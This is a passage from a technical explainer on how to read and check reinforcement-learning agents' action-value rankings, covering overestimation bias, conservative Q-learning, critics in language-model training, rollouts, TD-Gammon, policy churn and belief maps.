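It is best to combine states with a high spread, random states and states from games the agent lost, and to keep the results separate because they support different claims:

| States | What they can support | What they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| High spread | What the agent does where its own values suggest that much is at stake | How common the behavior is, or which dangers the agent overlooks |
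| Random | How often a pattern holds in normal play | What the agent does in rare situations |
| Before failures | Which decisions may have caused losses | Whether those decisions are worse than the ones in games it won |

The interpreter should group similar high-spread states and take one from each group, as Huang and colleagues did. Otherwise, 30 examples may all show much the same situation.

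Of the three, only random states directly give a reliable estimate of how often a pattern holds. If it holds in 90 of 100 random states from separate games, it probably holds in between 84% and 96% of all states. If it holds in all 100, exceptions could still make up about 3% of all states. A random sample is also likely to miss rare situations. If a situation occurs once in every 500 decisions, 100 random states have only an 18% chance of including it.

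States from lost games need to be compared with states from the same stage of won games. An agent that passed in 70% of its decisions late in lost games may seem too cautious, but not if it passed just as often at that stage of games it won. Some losses are also unavoidable. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, the agent could steer but not brake, so it often could not avoid a crash. Including states from several decisions before a loss makes the sample more likely to contain one where another action would have helped.

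The interpreter should decide how to select the states before reading any of them, and report the total number read along with the ones they discuss. To estimate an overall frequency from a sample that combines different groups of states, they need to weight each group by its share of normal play. Suppose a pattern holds in 24 of 30 states from the 5% with the highest spread, and in 57 of 60 random states from the other 95%. Adding these together gives 81 of 90, or 90%. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 95%, or about 94%. It is higher because the high-spread states, where the pattern is less common, make up a third of the sample but only a twentieth of the agent's decisions.

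## Why value estimates can be wrong

Choosing the right states to read does not help if the value estimates there are wrong. These errors often have a predictable direction that depends on how the agent learned, so an interpreter who knows the training method can often tell which entries in a top-action list are likely to be too high or too low.

### The top entry benefits from lucky errors

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.15 because the action with the highest error ranks first. With 391 legal actions, as in the Dou Dizhu hand from DouZero, the highest estimate averages about 0.30. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a reader would convert 0.30 to a 65% chance of winning, although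 the true chance is 50%.

The gap between the two highest estimates is also misleading. The second-highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.10, so the list typically shows a gap of 0.05 between two equally good actions.

This selection effect is strongest when the true values are close together. If two actions are both worth 0.50, the higher estimate is about 0.056 too high on average. If one is worth 0.50 and the other 0.30, the higher estimate is only about 0.02 too high on average, because the better action usually ranks first even when it isn't overestimated.

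The errors do not have to be random or independent, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove. Suppose m actions have the same true value, the errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is C, which is above zero. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten actions and C = 0.01, the minimum is about 0.033, which occurs when nine estimates are 0.033 too high and the tenth is 0.30 too low. This minimum shrinks as the number of actions grows, but van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the typical bias grows with the number of actions.

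Whenever someone ranks actions by imperfect value estimates, the selection effect favors overestimated actions, however the agent learned the estimates. Playing out the top actions gives new estimates that do not share the errors that helped put those actions at the top.

### How Q-learning spreads the bias

Q-learning also takes a maximum during training, because its target for an action includes the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate is too high, the network learns too high a value for the action, and this value is then used in the targets for earlier actions.

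Suppose every state has ten actions with a true value of 0, there is no discount, and each state adds new errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the estimates. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 0.15. One state earlier, all ten estimates center on 0.15 instead of 0, so the highest averages 0.31. In a game with six decisions, the highest estimate at the start averages about 0.92, although the true value of every action is 0.

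Van Hasselt and colleagues show that this bias can occur without noise in the game. In each state, they gave all ten actions the same true value. They then fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few states, leaving out different states for different actions. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves matched all the sampled points but were less accurate between them, which increased the overestimation, so a larger network won't necessarily reduce the bias.

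"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measures the bias in DQN by comparing its value estimates with the discounted rewards that the trained agent collected. In the six Atari games shown, DQN's estimates ended up consistently higher than the rewards, sometimes by a large factor. In two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began.

The error in value estimates usually differs in size between states and actions, so it can change which action ranks first. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking and the gaps between values would still be correct, as with potential-based shaping.

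*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by training two sets of estimates. One set selects the best action in the next state, and the other supplies that action's value for the target. If three actions are all worth 0, for example, the first set might estimate them at 0.12, −0.05 and 0.03, and the second at −0.02, 0.08 and 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning with the first set would use 0.12 in its target. Double Q-learning would select the same action but use the second set's value of −0.02. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's value for the selected action is as likely to be too low as too high.

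The method can also make values too low. In the earlier example with true values of 0.50 and 0.30, the first set picks the worse action about 8% of the time. The average target is therefore about 0.484, or 0.016 below the value of the best action. The ordinary maximum would give 0.505, which is closer. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews proposed fixes, including *Doubly Bounded Q-Learning*, which aims to reduce this underestimation.

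Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari, uses an older copy of the same network as its second set of estimates. Its values were much closer to the rewards the agent collected. But Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain in *Deep Double Q-learning* that some overestimation remains because the copy shares many of the network's errors. They trained two sets of estimates, each using the other in its targets, and reduced overestimation further. Their agent also outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

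The agent selects actions by the average of its two value estimates for each action, so an interpreter should average them before sorting. If the two estimates differ by 0.2, at least one of them is wrong by 0.1 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the two outputs share most of the network and can contain the same error.

More training also reduces the bias, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) studies a simple problem with k actions whose rewards have a standard deviation of σ. After n games, Q-learning's expected overestimation is at least of the order

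$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\log k}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of games halves this bound. Going from 10 actions to 391 makes the bound about ten times as large, because the same number of games has to cover many more actions. Keeping the bound unchanged with 391 actions would take about a hundred times as many games.

Monte Carlo training avoids this feedback because its targets are the results of finished games and don't include a maximum over estimated values. DouZero's values therefore don't accumulate this bias from one decision to the next. But an action can still rank first because its value was overestimated, since the agent and the interpreter both pick the highest of many imperfect estimates.

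### Actions with too little data

A *supported action* is one that the agent took often enough in similar states during training for its value estimate to be based on data. For other actions, the network still outputs an estimate, but extrapolates it from different states, where the action may have had very different results.

*Learning Policies from Human Data for Skat* (Rebstock, Solinas and Buro, 2019) shows how badly value estimates can go wrong. Skat is a German card game for three players. Each gets ten cards, and two more, called the skat, stay face down. The player who wins the bidding, called the soloist, plays alone against the other two. The soloist either picks up the skat and discards two cards or raises the stakes by playing a "hand" game without looking at it. The soloist also chooses the contract. In a suit contract, for example, one suit and the jacks are trumps, while in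 Null the soloist has to lose every trick. Null Ouvert is the same as Null, but with the soloist's cards face up.

Rebstock and colleagues trained two networks, each on more than 20 million decisions from games between people. One estimated the points from picking up the skat or declaring each type of hand game. The other estimated the points from each contract after picking up the skat. Training compared only the estimate for the action a person had taken with the actual result, so it did not correct the estimates for the other actions in that state.

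Null Ouvert is rare, worth a lot of points, and usually won, because people declare it when their cards suit it. The network therefore also gave it a high value with unfamiliar hands where it was a bad choice. The average error would not reveal this problem, because it too covers only actions that people took. On new games, the typical error was about 25 points for the first network and 30 for the second, which Rebstock and colleagues consider reasonable for a game with such large scores.

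To test the values, they played 5,000 matches of six games each against Kermit, the strongest Skat program at the time. Kermit's method played the cards for both sides, so the programs differed only in how they bid and chose contracts. All three versions below used the same bidding setting:

| How the program chose its contract | Points per game compared with Kermit |
|---|---|
| The highest estimated value | −75.59 |
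| The choice people were most likely to make | +0.37 (not statistically significant) |
| The highest value among choices with a predicted probability of at least 10% | +0.97 |

The probabilities came from separate networks that predicted what people would do. All three versions played as soloist in 33.8% of games, so differences in how often they won the bidding cannot explain the results.

Null Ouvert does not seem to have been the main cause of the value-only program's losses. The program declared it in only 0.3% of games, compared with 1.4% for the program with the 10% limit. But it played 96% of its suit contracts as hand games, which Rebstock and colleagues call absurd. A soloist who loses a game loses 50 points plus twice the game's value.

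The last row of the table shows that the values were still useful, because among choices that people were reasonably likely to make, picking the highest-valued one did better than copying the most likely one. An interpreter can apply a similar limit by marking unsupported actions in the list. The right cutoff depends on the amount of data, and Rebstock and colleagues had no theoretical reason for choosing 10%.

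These networks learned from human games and were never trained on the results of their own choices. An agent that learns through self-play would try an overvalued contract, lose, and lower its estimate. Errors as large as those in the Skat program are therefore less likely to remain among a self-play agent's highest-valued actions, except in rare states, where the agent may not have had enough opportunities to correct them.

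### Low values that the agent never corrects

Self-play is slow to correct values that are too low, because the agent avoids those actions and so collects little evidence that could raise their values. Suppose an action wins half the time but loses on its first three tries, which happens one time in eight. The agent may then give it a value close to −1 and switch to other actions. If the agent explores in 1% of its decisions by picking at random from 391 actions, it tries each one about once in 39,100 visits to that state. The network may still raise the estimate by learning from similar states, but the action's own results will contribute very little.

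The mahjong engine Mortal, which many people use to review their games, lists a Q-value for each possible move, but these values are hard to interpret. The other moves sometimes have much lower values than the best one, and Mortal's developer, Equim, writes in *FAQ* that these lower values may be inaccurate. Equim developed Mortal to play well, and the values of inferior moves matter only for deciding what to explore during training. To estimate them better, the agent would have to try bad moves more often. Mahjong results vary so much that some of those moves would look good by chance, which could make Mortal play worse.

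Suppose Mortal gives one discard a value of 3 and another a value of −2. A player who chose the second did not necessarily lose 5 points of expected value. Instead of the raw Q-values, Equim recommends reading the percentages Mortal computes from them with softmax, but warns that a low percentage means Mortal is less likely to try the move, not that the move is worse.

The unit of the Q-values is also confusing. They estimate how much the expected value of the player's final ranking will change by the start of the next round. In Equim's example, a player has a 29.5% chance of finishing first, 32.5% of finishing second, 27.4% of finishing third and 10.5% of finishing last. With ranking points of 90, 45, 0 and −135, the expected value at the start of the round is about 27 points. A Q-value of 3 would mean an estimated rise to about 30. But training does not always use the same ranking points,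 so this conversion is uncertain. Equim considered removing the Q-values from the table because they are easy to misread.

Errors in the estimated values of the worst moves can also distort summaries of many decisions. Mortal's review tool rates a player by scoring each move from 0 for the lowest Q-value in the state to 1 for the highest, averaging the scores, squaring the average, and multiplying by 100. If every move is 0.1 below the best and the worst option is 1.0 below it, the average is 0.90 and the rating is 81. If the network puts the worst option 2.0 below the best, the same moves average 0.95 and the rating rises to 90. Equim says the rating is not a reliable measurement.

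Mortal sometimes plays a move that contradicts its own table, but for a different reason. In the last round, a hand-written rule overrides the network to stop Mortal from winning a hand that would leave it in last place overall. The review shows the final decision on a separate line above the table, and Equim tells users to trust that line when the two conflict.

### Training that lowers untried actions on purpose

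*Offline* reinforcement learning uses only recorded games. The agent cannot try an overvalued action and learn from the result, so some methods deliberately lower the values of actions that are rare in the records. A common one is conservative Q-learning, or CQL, a method from 2020. For each recorded state s and action a₀, it adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_0)\right]$$

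Reducing this penalty lowers the values of all the actions, especially the highest ones, while raising the value of the recorded action. If an action is common in the data, its results counteract the penalty, but an action that never appears has no results to raise its value again.

The effect can be large even for actions that appear in the data. Suppose two actions both have an average return of 0.5, but players took the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the ordinary training error is half the squared error, α is 0.1, and there are no later decisions, CQL's values settle at about 0.53 for the first action and 0.19 for the second. The gap of 0.35 comes entirely from how often players took each action.

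A member of the mahjong community trained *Mortal-S42*, a network for Mortal. The last stage of training used CQL on about 269,000 recorded games, half of them between high-ranked players on the platform Mahjong Soul and the rest from another platform, Tenhou. The network's documentation describes its Q-values as relative scores for actions, "not calibrated win probabilities".

A low value from such a network may therefore mean that strong players rarely made the move in similar states. Strong players often avoid a move for good reason, so the move may well be bad. But the low value is not independent evidence of this, because the penalty would lower the value even if the move were good. The interpreter can check how often the move appears in the training games. If the move is common, its low value more likely reflects poor results.

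Lack of data led the Skat program to value rare actions too highly, whereas it leads CQL to value them too low. An interpreter therefore needs to know how the training method treats rare actions to tell whether their values are likely to be too high or too low.

### Critics in language models

With a PPO critic, an interpreter could try to rank a language model's possible next steps by looking one step ahead, adding each step to the unfinished answer and reading the critic's new value. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested how well this works for DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model trained on mathematics, using competition problems. The procedure was as follows:

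1. Take an unfinished solution and have the model write five possible next steps.
2. Let the model continue 256 times from each step, and use the share of correct final answers as that step's true value.
3. Check whether the critic gives its highest value to the step with the highest true value.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For most of training, the critic did little better, and it improved only slightly.

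In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critic scored well on a standard measure called *explained variance*, the share of the variation in results that its predictions account for. Its score was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can do well on this measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it ranks the steps within a problem poorly. For example, it might correctly predict a 90% success rate on one problem and 10% on another, but be unable to tell which of two next steps would raise the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The researchers also found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so the differences that matter for ranking are often small.

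Noise in the test could explain part of the result, but it cannot explain most of it. With 256 continuations, a step's measured value has a standard error of up to 0.03, so a step may sometimes look best by chance. But VinePPO, the method Kazemnejad and colleagues propose, replaces the critic with the average result of a few continuations, nine by default. These averages are much noisier than the reference values, yet they identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training.

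Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether the critic's estimate rises and falls with the chance of success within a single answer. They estimated that chance at nine points in each answer by generating 128 continuations from each point. A critic trained with PPO on Qwen3-8B-Base got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one answer, the chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the critic's estimate rose by almost 4.

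Wang and colleagues redesigned the critic to track the *log-odds* of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) as a running total that each token raises or lowers. If the chance of success is 50% and the next token is twice as likely in answers that will succeed as in answers that will fail, the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1 and the chance rises to 67%. The new critic learns these increments from the final results alone.

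When both kinds of critic were trained on answers from the same fixed language model, with the same training objective, the new design predicted the direction correctly 52.71% of the time and the standard one 50.70%. In full training runs, the new design raised the language model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 37.5% to 45.9%. Even a slightly better critic can help training, which combines its estimates over a very large number of answers. An interpreter trying to explain one step can't combine estimates this way, so a critic that is right 53% of the time is almost useless for that. The direction test also compares successive points in one answer, so it does not show whether the new critic is better at ranking alternative next steps.

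## Checking the ranking by playing actions out and retraining

An interpreter who can run the game can check the agent's value estimates by playing each action many times from the same state and comparing the average results with the estimates. They can also compare the ranking for that state with those from earlier or later versions of the agent, and from agents trained separately, to see whether it depends on when training stopped or on chance events during training.

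### Playing each action out

A *rollout* is one game played on from a chosen state. Checking a top-action list with rollouts takes five steps:

1. Save the state and choose the actions to compare, usually the top two or three.
2. Force the agent to take one of them.
3. Let the agent and its opponents follow their usual policies to the end of the game, and record the return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times for each action, and average the returns.
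5. Compare each average with the value estimate, and the differences between averages with the gaps on the list.

This matches the definition of an action value. The method also resembles the measurement of true criticality, except that the interpreter chooses the forced action instead of drawing it at random.

The return has to use the same reward and discount as training, or the averages and the estimates will measure different things. The rollouts also have to follow the policy that the interpreter wants to explain. If a Go program uses search, letting its network finish the games without it would be much faster but would measure a weaker player. The opponents matter too. DouZero learned its values by playing against copies of itself, so rollouts against a weaker program could give higher averages even if the estimates were accurate.

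In games with dice or cards, much of the variation between rollouts is luck. The interpreter can remove some of it by using the same deal and dice for the tenth rollout of one action as for the tenth rollout of the other, and likewise for every other pair. Programs do this by starting the random number generator from the same *seed* for both rollouts. With a single generator, if one game uses an extra random number, the two games can get different dice rolls and choices from then on, so it is safer to use separate generators for the deal, the dice and each player's random choices.

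### Dealing the hidden cards again

In a card game, the saved position includes the opponents' hands, which the agent could not see. Rollouts from that position show how an action does against those particular hands, whereas the agent's value estimate is an average over all the hands its opponents might hold. The interpreter therefore has to deal the unseen cards again for each rollout, consistent with what the agent knew, including its own cards, the cards already played and the number of cards in each opponent's hand.

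DouZero's questionable pass with the Black Joker shows why the rollouts should use new deals of the hidden cards. The landlord held the Red Joker, so every rollout with the actual cards would give −1 for both actions and hide the mistake. With new deals, the peasant's teammate would hold the Red Joker in many of the rollouts, and the averages could show how much worse the pass is than the other action.

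Dealing the unseen cards at random is not quite right either, because the opponents' earlier moves are evidence about their hands. In that position, a random deal gives the landlord the Red Joker 15% of the time. Suppose the landlord had a 40% chance of making its earlier moves if it held the Red Joker and a 10% chance if it did not. The chance that it holds the card is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.085), or about 41%. An interpreter who has the opponents' policies can weight each deal by how likely they would have been to make their earlier moves with those hands. If the opponents are greedy, this means discarding every deal in which they would have moved differently.

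### How many rollouts are enough

When a win gives +1 and a loss −1, an action with an average return of q has a variance of 1 − q². The number of separate rollouts needed for each of two actions is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[(1-q_1^2)+(1-q_2^2)\right]}{(q_1-q_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good actions to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real gap of the stated size. In DouZero's main example, the two values are 0.971 and 0.808, so the formula gives 7.85 × (0.057 + 0.347) / 0.0266, or about 120 rollouts per action.

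Smaller gaps take many more games:

| Values compared | Gap | Rollouts per action, separate deals | Rollouts per action, shared deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.971 and 0.808 | 0.163 | 120 | 110 |
| 0.42 and 0.35 | 0.07 | 2,700 | 630 |
| 0.025 and −0.025 | 0.05 | 6,300 | 1,250 |
| 0.005 and −0.005 | 0.01 | 157,000 | 31,400 |

The last column assumes that both actions give the same result in 90% of deals. The difference is then 0 in those deals and 2 or −2 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.4. With separate deals and values near zero, the variance is about 2. Sharing deals barely helps in the first row because DouZero wins so often with either action that luck adds little variation.

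This many rollouts is enough to tell which action is better, but not to estimate the gap precisely. With 120 separate rollouts per action, the 95% confidence interval for DouZero's gap would run from about 0.05 to 0.28. The formula is also rough when losses are rare, and DouZero would lose only about two of the 120 games after leading the 3, so playing a few hundred games is more sensible.

A gap of 0.01 near zero is half a percentage point of winning chance. Putting both actions in the near-optimal set is usually better than playing 157,000 games for each. To check whether such small preferences are right in general, the interpreter can spread the rollouts over many states and test the average gap, which doesn't require settling which action is better in any single state.

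The interpreter should choose the number of rollouts in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces too many false findings. Rolling out 20 actions and reporting the highest average also introduces the same selection bias that makes the top value estimate too high. Averaging a new set of rollouts for that action removes this bias.

### TD-Gammon's surprising moves

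Backgammon players were using rollouts this way by the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned the game by playing against itself. Its network estimated the *equity* of the position after each legal move, and the program chose the move with the highest estimate. Equity is the number of points the player can expect to win or lose. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

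TD-Gammon's play differed from experts' on some of the most common opening moves. For 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, leaves a lone checker that the opponent can hit and send back, but quickly builds a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost checkers. In 1992, Robertie published a rollout analysis by TD-Gammon in which slotting did worse. A few top players tried the program's move and had some notable tournament successes. By 1995, slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

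Tesauro also discusses a move from the final match of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon recommended moving two of the checkers differently, and in its rollouts that play was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

TD-Gammon played both sides in these rollouts, so they measured which move was better if both players continued like TD-Gammon. Interpreting TD-Gammon requires this comparison, but it may not identify the best move in backgammon, because the program's later mistakes might favor one of the moves. Tesauro reports that this was apparently not a major problem in practice. Experts trusted even intermediate programs' rollouts for choosing moves in most normal positions, but less for deciding when to double the stakes. The players' tournament results also support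 the new opening, though less precisely. Neither the rollouts nor the tournament results explain why TD-Gammon's network preferred the opening.

### Errors that cancel out

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that the errors for different moves were highly correlated. Each move changes the same starting position only slightly, so the estimates for the resulting positions tend to be off by about the same amount.

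Suppose two moves have true equities of 0.12 and 0.09, and the network estimates them at 0.24 and 0.20. Both estimates are far too high, but the ranking is correct and the gap is 0.04 instead of 0.03. If each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the error in the gap is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.14 for independent errors but only 0.02 for a correlation of 0.98.

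Rollouts that average lower than the value estimates therefore don't necessarily show that the ranking is wrong. The interpreter has to check the gaps between actions separately. Errors in the estimates probably cancel less when the actions lead to very different positions, such as playing a bomb and keeping it.

### Policy churn

Rollouts test the agent as it is, but its ranking might have been different if training had stopped slightly earlier. Schaul and colleagues measured how often this happens and named the rapid change of the greedy action during training *policy churn*. Their measure compares two policies, π and π′:

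$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a\left|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\right|\right]$$

This measure adds up the probability that moves from some actions to others in each state, then averages over states. If a policy's probabilities for two actions change from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, the result for that state is 0.1. For greedy policies, the measure is the share of states in which the top action changes.

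Schaul and colleagues compared each agent's network with a copy that was one training update older, using states from the agent's stored experience. On 15 Atari games, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Each Double DQN update used only 32 recorded moves. At 10% per update, an agent that makes ten million updates would change its greedy action in each state about a million times on average. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one.

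Some of these changes are improvements, but many are not. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's performance had leveled off. If training had ended one update earlier, someone reading that agent's top actions would have seen a different one in about one state in 20.

For R2D2, the share of states with a different greedy action rose quickly and then leveled off, usually between 20% and 60%. After 100 updates, the share was generally not much higher than after 20. This suggests that the greedy action keeps switching in some states and stays the same in the others.

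### Why the top action keeps switching

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn by changing one part of training at a time. In one set of experiments, they trained Double DQN normally for 50 million frames and then continued with data from a fixed policy, so that the agent's changing behavior no longer affected its training data. Churn stayed high, as it did when they replaced the Q-learning targets with the results of actual play. It fell sharply only when they froze every layer of the network except the last. They conclude that the most likely cause is a combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which each update can change the values of all actions in all states.

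Even when the researchers gave R2D2 three copies of each joystick action, the switches did not concentrate among copies of the same action. But small action gaps do contribute to churn, which fell substantially when the researchers used advantage learning, a method that widens the gaps by lowering the values of actions other than the best one.

The connection with gaps is clearer in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball, because the researchers could calculate the true values. Long after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most switches occurred in states where the best actions were exactly tied. Switches became increasingly rare in states where the choice mattered. This is compatible with the finding about duplicates, since actions with different effects can still be equally good. For example, while the ball is high, the paddle can move now or wait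 and still catch it.

Churn also occurs in other kinds of agent. In a preliminary test by Schaul and colleagues, an actor-critic agent's policy changed about as much as those of the other Atari agents, until the step size of its updates was reduced to zero. The ranking then stops changing because the network stops changing, but a choice between nearly equal actions remains just as arbitrary.

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, Tang and Berseth (2024) also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC. They argue that an update for one group of states can change the values and preferred actions in others, and that these changes then bias the next update, causing more churn. Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a separate group of states. It reduced churn and usually improved performance, which means much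 of the churn is unnecessary. However, Schaul and colleagues found that churn also helps agents explore. Several Atari agents learned well without any deliberately random actions after the start of training, but performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn.

### Agents trained separately

Agents that start from different random seeds can differ much more than successive versions of one agent. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained agents ten times on each of 18 simulated control tasks. With standard methods, the agents achieved high returns, but their policies differed greatly between runs. In a task where a two-legged "cheetah" has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump.

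Their method, QED, makes the agent act more randomly in states where its value estimates are uncertain, particularly early in training. Suppose an agent from one run values two actions at 0.5 and 0.4, and an agent from another run values them at 0.4 and 0.5. If both act greedily, they always choose different actions. With softmax and a temperature of 0.1, the first agent picks the first action 73% of the time and the second picks it 27%. At a temperature of 1, the figures are 52% and 48%. When well tuned, QED reduced the differences between runs about a hundredfold without lowering returns. The agents' average actions also became more similar, so the added randomness was not the only reason for the reduction.

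QED estimates how uncertain the values are from the disagreement between two critics trained in the same run. Hussing and colleagues report evidence that, early in training, this disagreement correlates with the disagreement between separate runs. Someone interpreting a single agent with two critics could therefore use the critics' disagreement as a rough warning that another run might rank the actions differently. This check is weaker than comparing separate runs because the two critics learn from the same data.

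*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) measures how often pairs of separately trained agents that choose by action value pick the same action in recorded states from Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. It attributes low agreement partly to small action gaps. Rounding all values to multiples of 0.4 increased agreement, but in Breakout the agents sometimes agreed on bad actions and scored poorly. Combining rounding with a penalty on large network weights kept the higher agreement without a clear loss of performance.

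Rounding can also create artificial agreement. Values of 2.31 and 2.30 both become 2.3, and agents that break ties by list order will then all choose the same action. An interpreter should count such cases as ties.

### Comparing the lists

To compare top-action lists, the interpreter needs several saved versions, or *checkpoints*, from one training run and ideally a few agents trained from different seeds. Retraining can be affordable for small agents. Each Atari run in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* took about two and a half hours. The comparison then works as follows:

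1. Measure how well each checkpoint plays, and keep those with similar performance.
2. Collect a few hundred states from separate games, including games played by each of the agents.
3. Record each agent's top-action list and action gap in every state, and group duplicate actions.
4. For each pair of agents, count how often their top actions match, separately for large and small gaps.
5. Where they differ, check how much value each agent would expect to lose by taking the other's action.

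The first step matters because the last checkpoint may be a poor one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that the final policy of an actor-critic method on standard control tasks can be considerably worse than the best one from the same run. Testing a few checkpoints at regular intervals and picking the best can also miss that policy. A disagreement with a checkpoint that plays badly is weak evidence about the agent's preferences.

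The interpreter should also decide which runs to include before comparing them. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that choosing which random seeds to report can bias research results. Training ten agents and reporting only the three that share a preference would introduce the same bias.

Suppose two agents choose the same action in 70% of 400 states. They agree in 95% of the states where both have a gap above 0.10, and in 45% of those where both gaps are below 0.02. The 45% may be no better than chance. If each agent passes in 60% of those low-gap states and splits the rest equally between two other actions, unrelated choices would match 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04, or 44%, of the time. The interpreter can reasonably look for a shared reason behind the choices with large gaps, but not behind the others.

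### What agreement and disagreement mean

If an action ranks first in all of the last ten checkpoints, the preference does not depend on exactly when training stopped. If it ranks first in only four of them and the gaps are small, the latest updates may be the only reason for the choice. If the gaps are large, the agent may still be learning, and the interpreter should check whether the change improved its results. Checkpoints should be at least 100 updates apart, since closer ones may agree because little has changed. Even distant checkpoints are not independent, because later ones inherit the mistakes of earlier ones.

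Agreement between separately trained agents is stronger evidence that the preference comes from the game, the reward or the training method rather than from chance events in one run, but it does not show that the preference is right. If the training method lowers the values of rare actions, as CQL does, every run may assign too low a value to the same good move, and only rollouts would reveal the error.

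A reading of one agent can be right even if agents from separate runs disagree. Suppose agent A prefers a cautious lead and agent B an aggressive one. When A plays on, the cautious lead averages 0.30 and the aggressive one 0.20. When B plays on, the cautious lead averages 0.22 and the aggressive one 0.31. Both rankings are correct because each agent is better at following up its own choice. An explanation of A's preference therefore has to mention how A plays afterward, and it will not apply to every agent trained on the game.

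Even perfect agreement does not show that agents choose for the same reason. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks from different seeds to imitate the same expert in a game where a taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then checked every situation each network could reach and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. But when they tested how strongly each input affected the outputs, some of the networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse.

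Gross and colleagues took five of these identically behaving networks and increased the number of jobs to seven. One network always completed them, two never did, and the other two succeeded 94% and 18% of the time. These networks learned by imitation, not from rewards, but the same problem can arise whenever agents agree only on the states someone checked. The comparison should therefore include some states outside normal play, where agents that usually choose the same action may differ.

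## Explaining a preference by its expected consequences

A value estimate can be accurate and consistent across training runs without explaining why an action is good. It adds up all the rewards the agent can expect, so it does not show which events would bring them or when. Several methods supply this information. Some require retraining the agent, while others need only a simulator.

### What a value leaves out

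Suppose action A always brings a reward of 1, while action B brings 2 half the time and 0 the other half. Both have a value of 1, so someone who sees only the values can't tell which action is the gamble. An agent like C51, which estimates a probability for each possible return, would distinguish them, but not two actions that always bring a reward of 1 through completely different events.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that an agent's Q-values after training aren't enough to work out which future states it expects. Their proof uses a game of two moves. The first move leads to either an upper or a lower state, and in both states the better second move earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and so does the starting state. That value is the same whichever of the two best routes the agent follows, so we can't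 infer the route from it.

This result applies to inference from values alone. An interpreter who can run the game can let the agent play on after each action and see what happens. But this doesn't show which outcomes shaped the agent's estimates during training, which is what Yau and colleagues wanted to know.

### Recording expected states during training

Their solution is to learn a second record alongside the Q-values, called a *belief map*. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) lists how many times the agent can expect to visit every pair of state and action from then on, with later visits discounted. After each move, the program updates the map along with the Q-value:

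$$H(s,a)\leftarrow H(s,a)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma H(s',a^{*})-H(s,a)\right]$$

Here **1** is a list with a 1 for the pair just visited and 0 elsewhere, and a\* is the greedy action in the next state. The rule is the same as in Q-learning, except that it counts visits instead of rewards. Multiplying each pair's expected visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds exactly throughout training if the program stores both records as tables that start at zero and each pair always brings the same reward.

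In the example above, A's map would show one visit to an outcome worth 1. B's would show half a visit to an outcome worth 2 and half a visit to one worth 0. The total value is 1 in both cases, but the maps differ.

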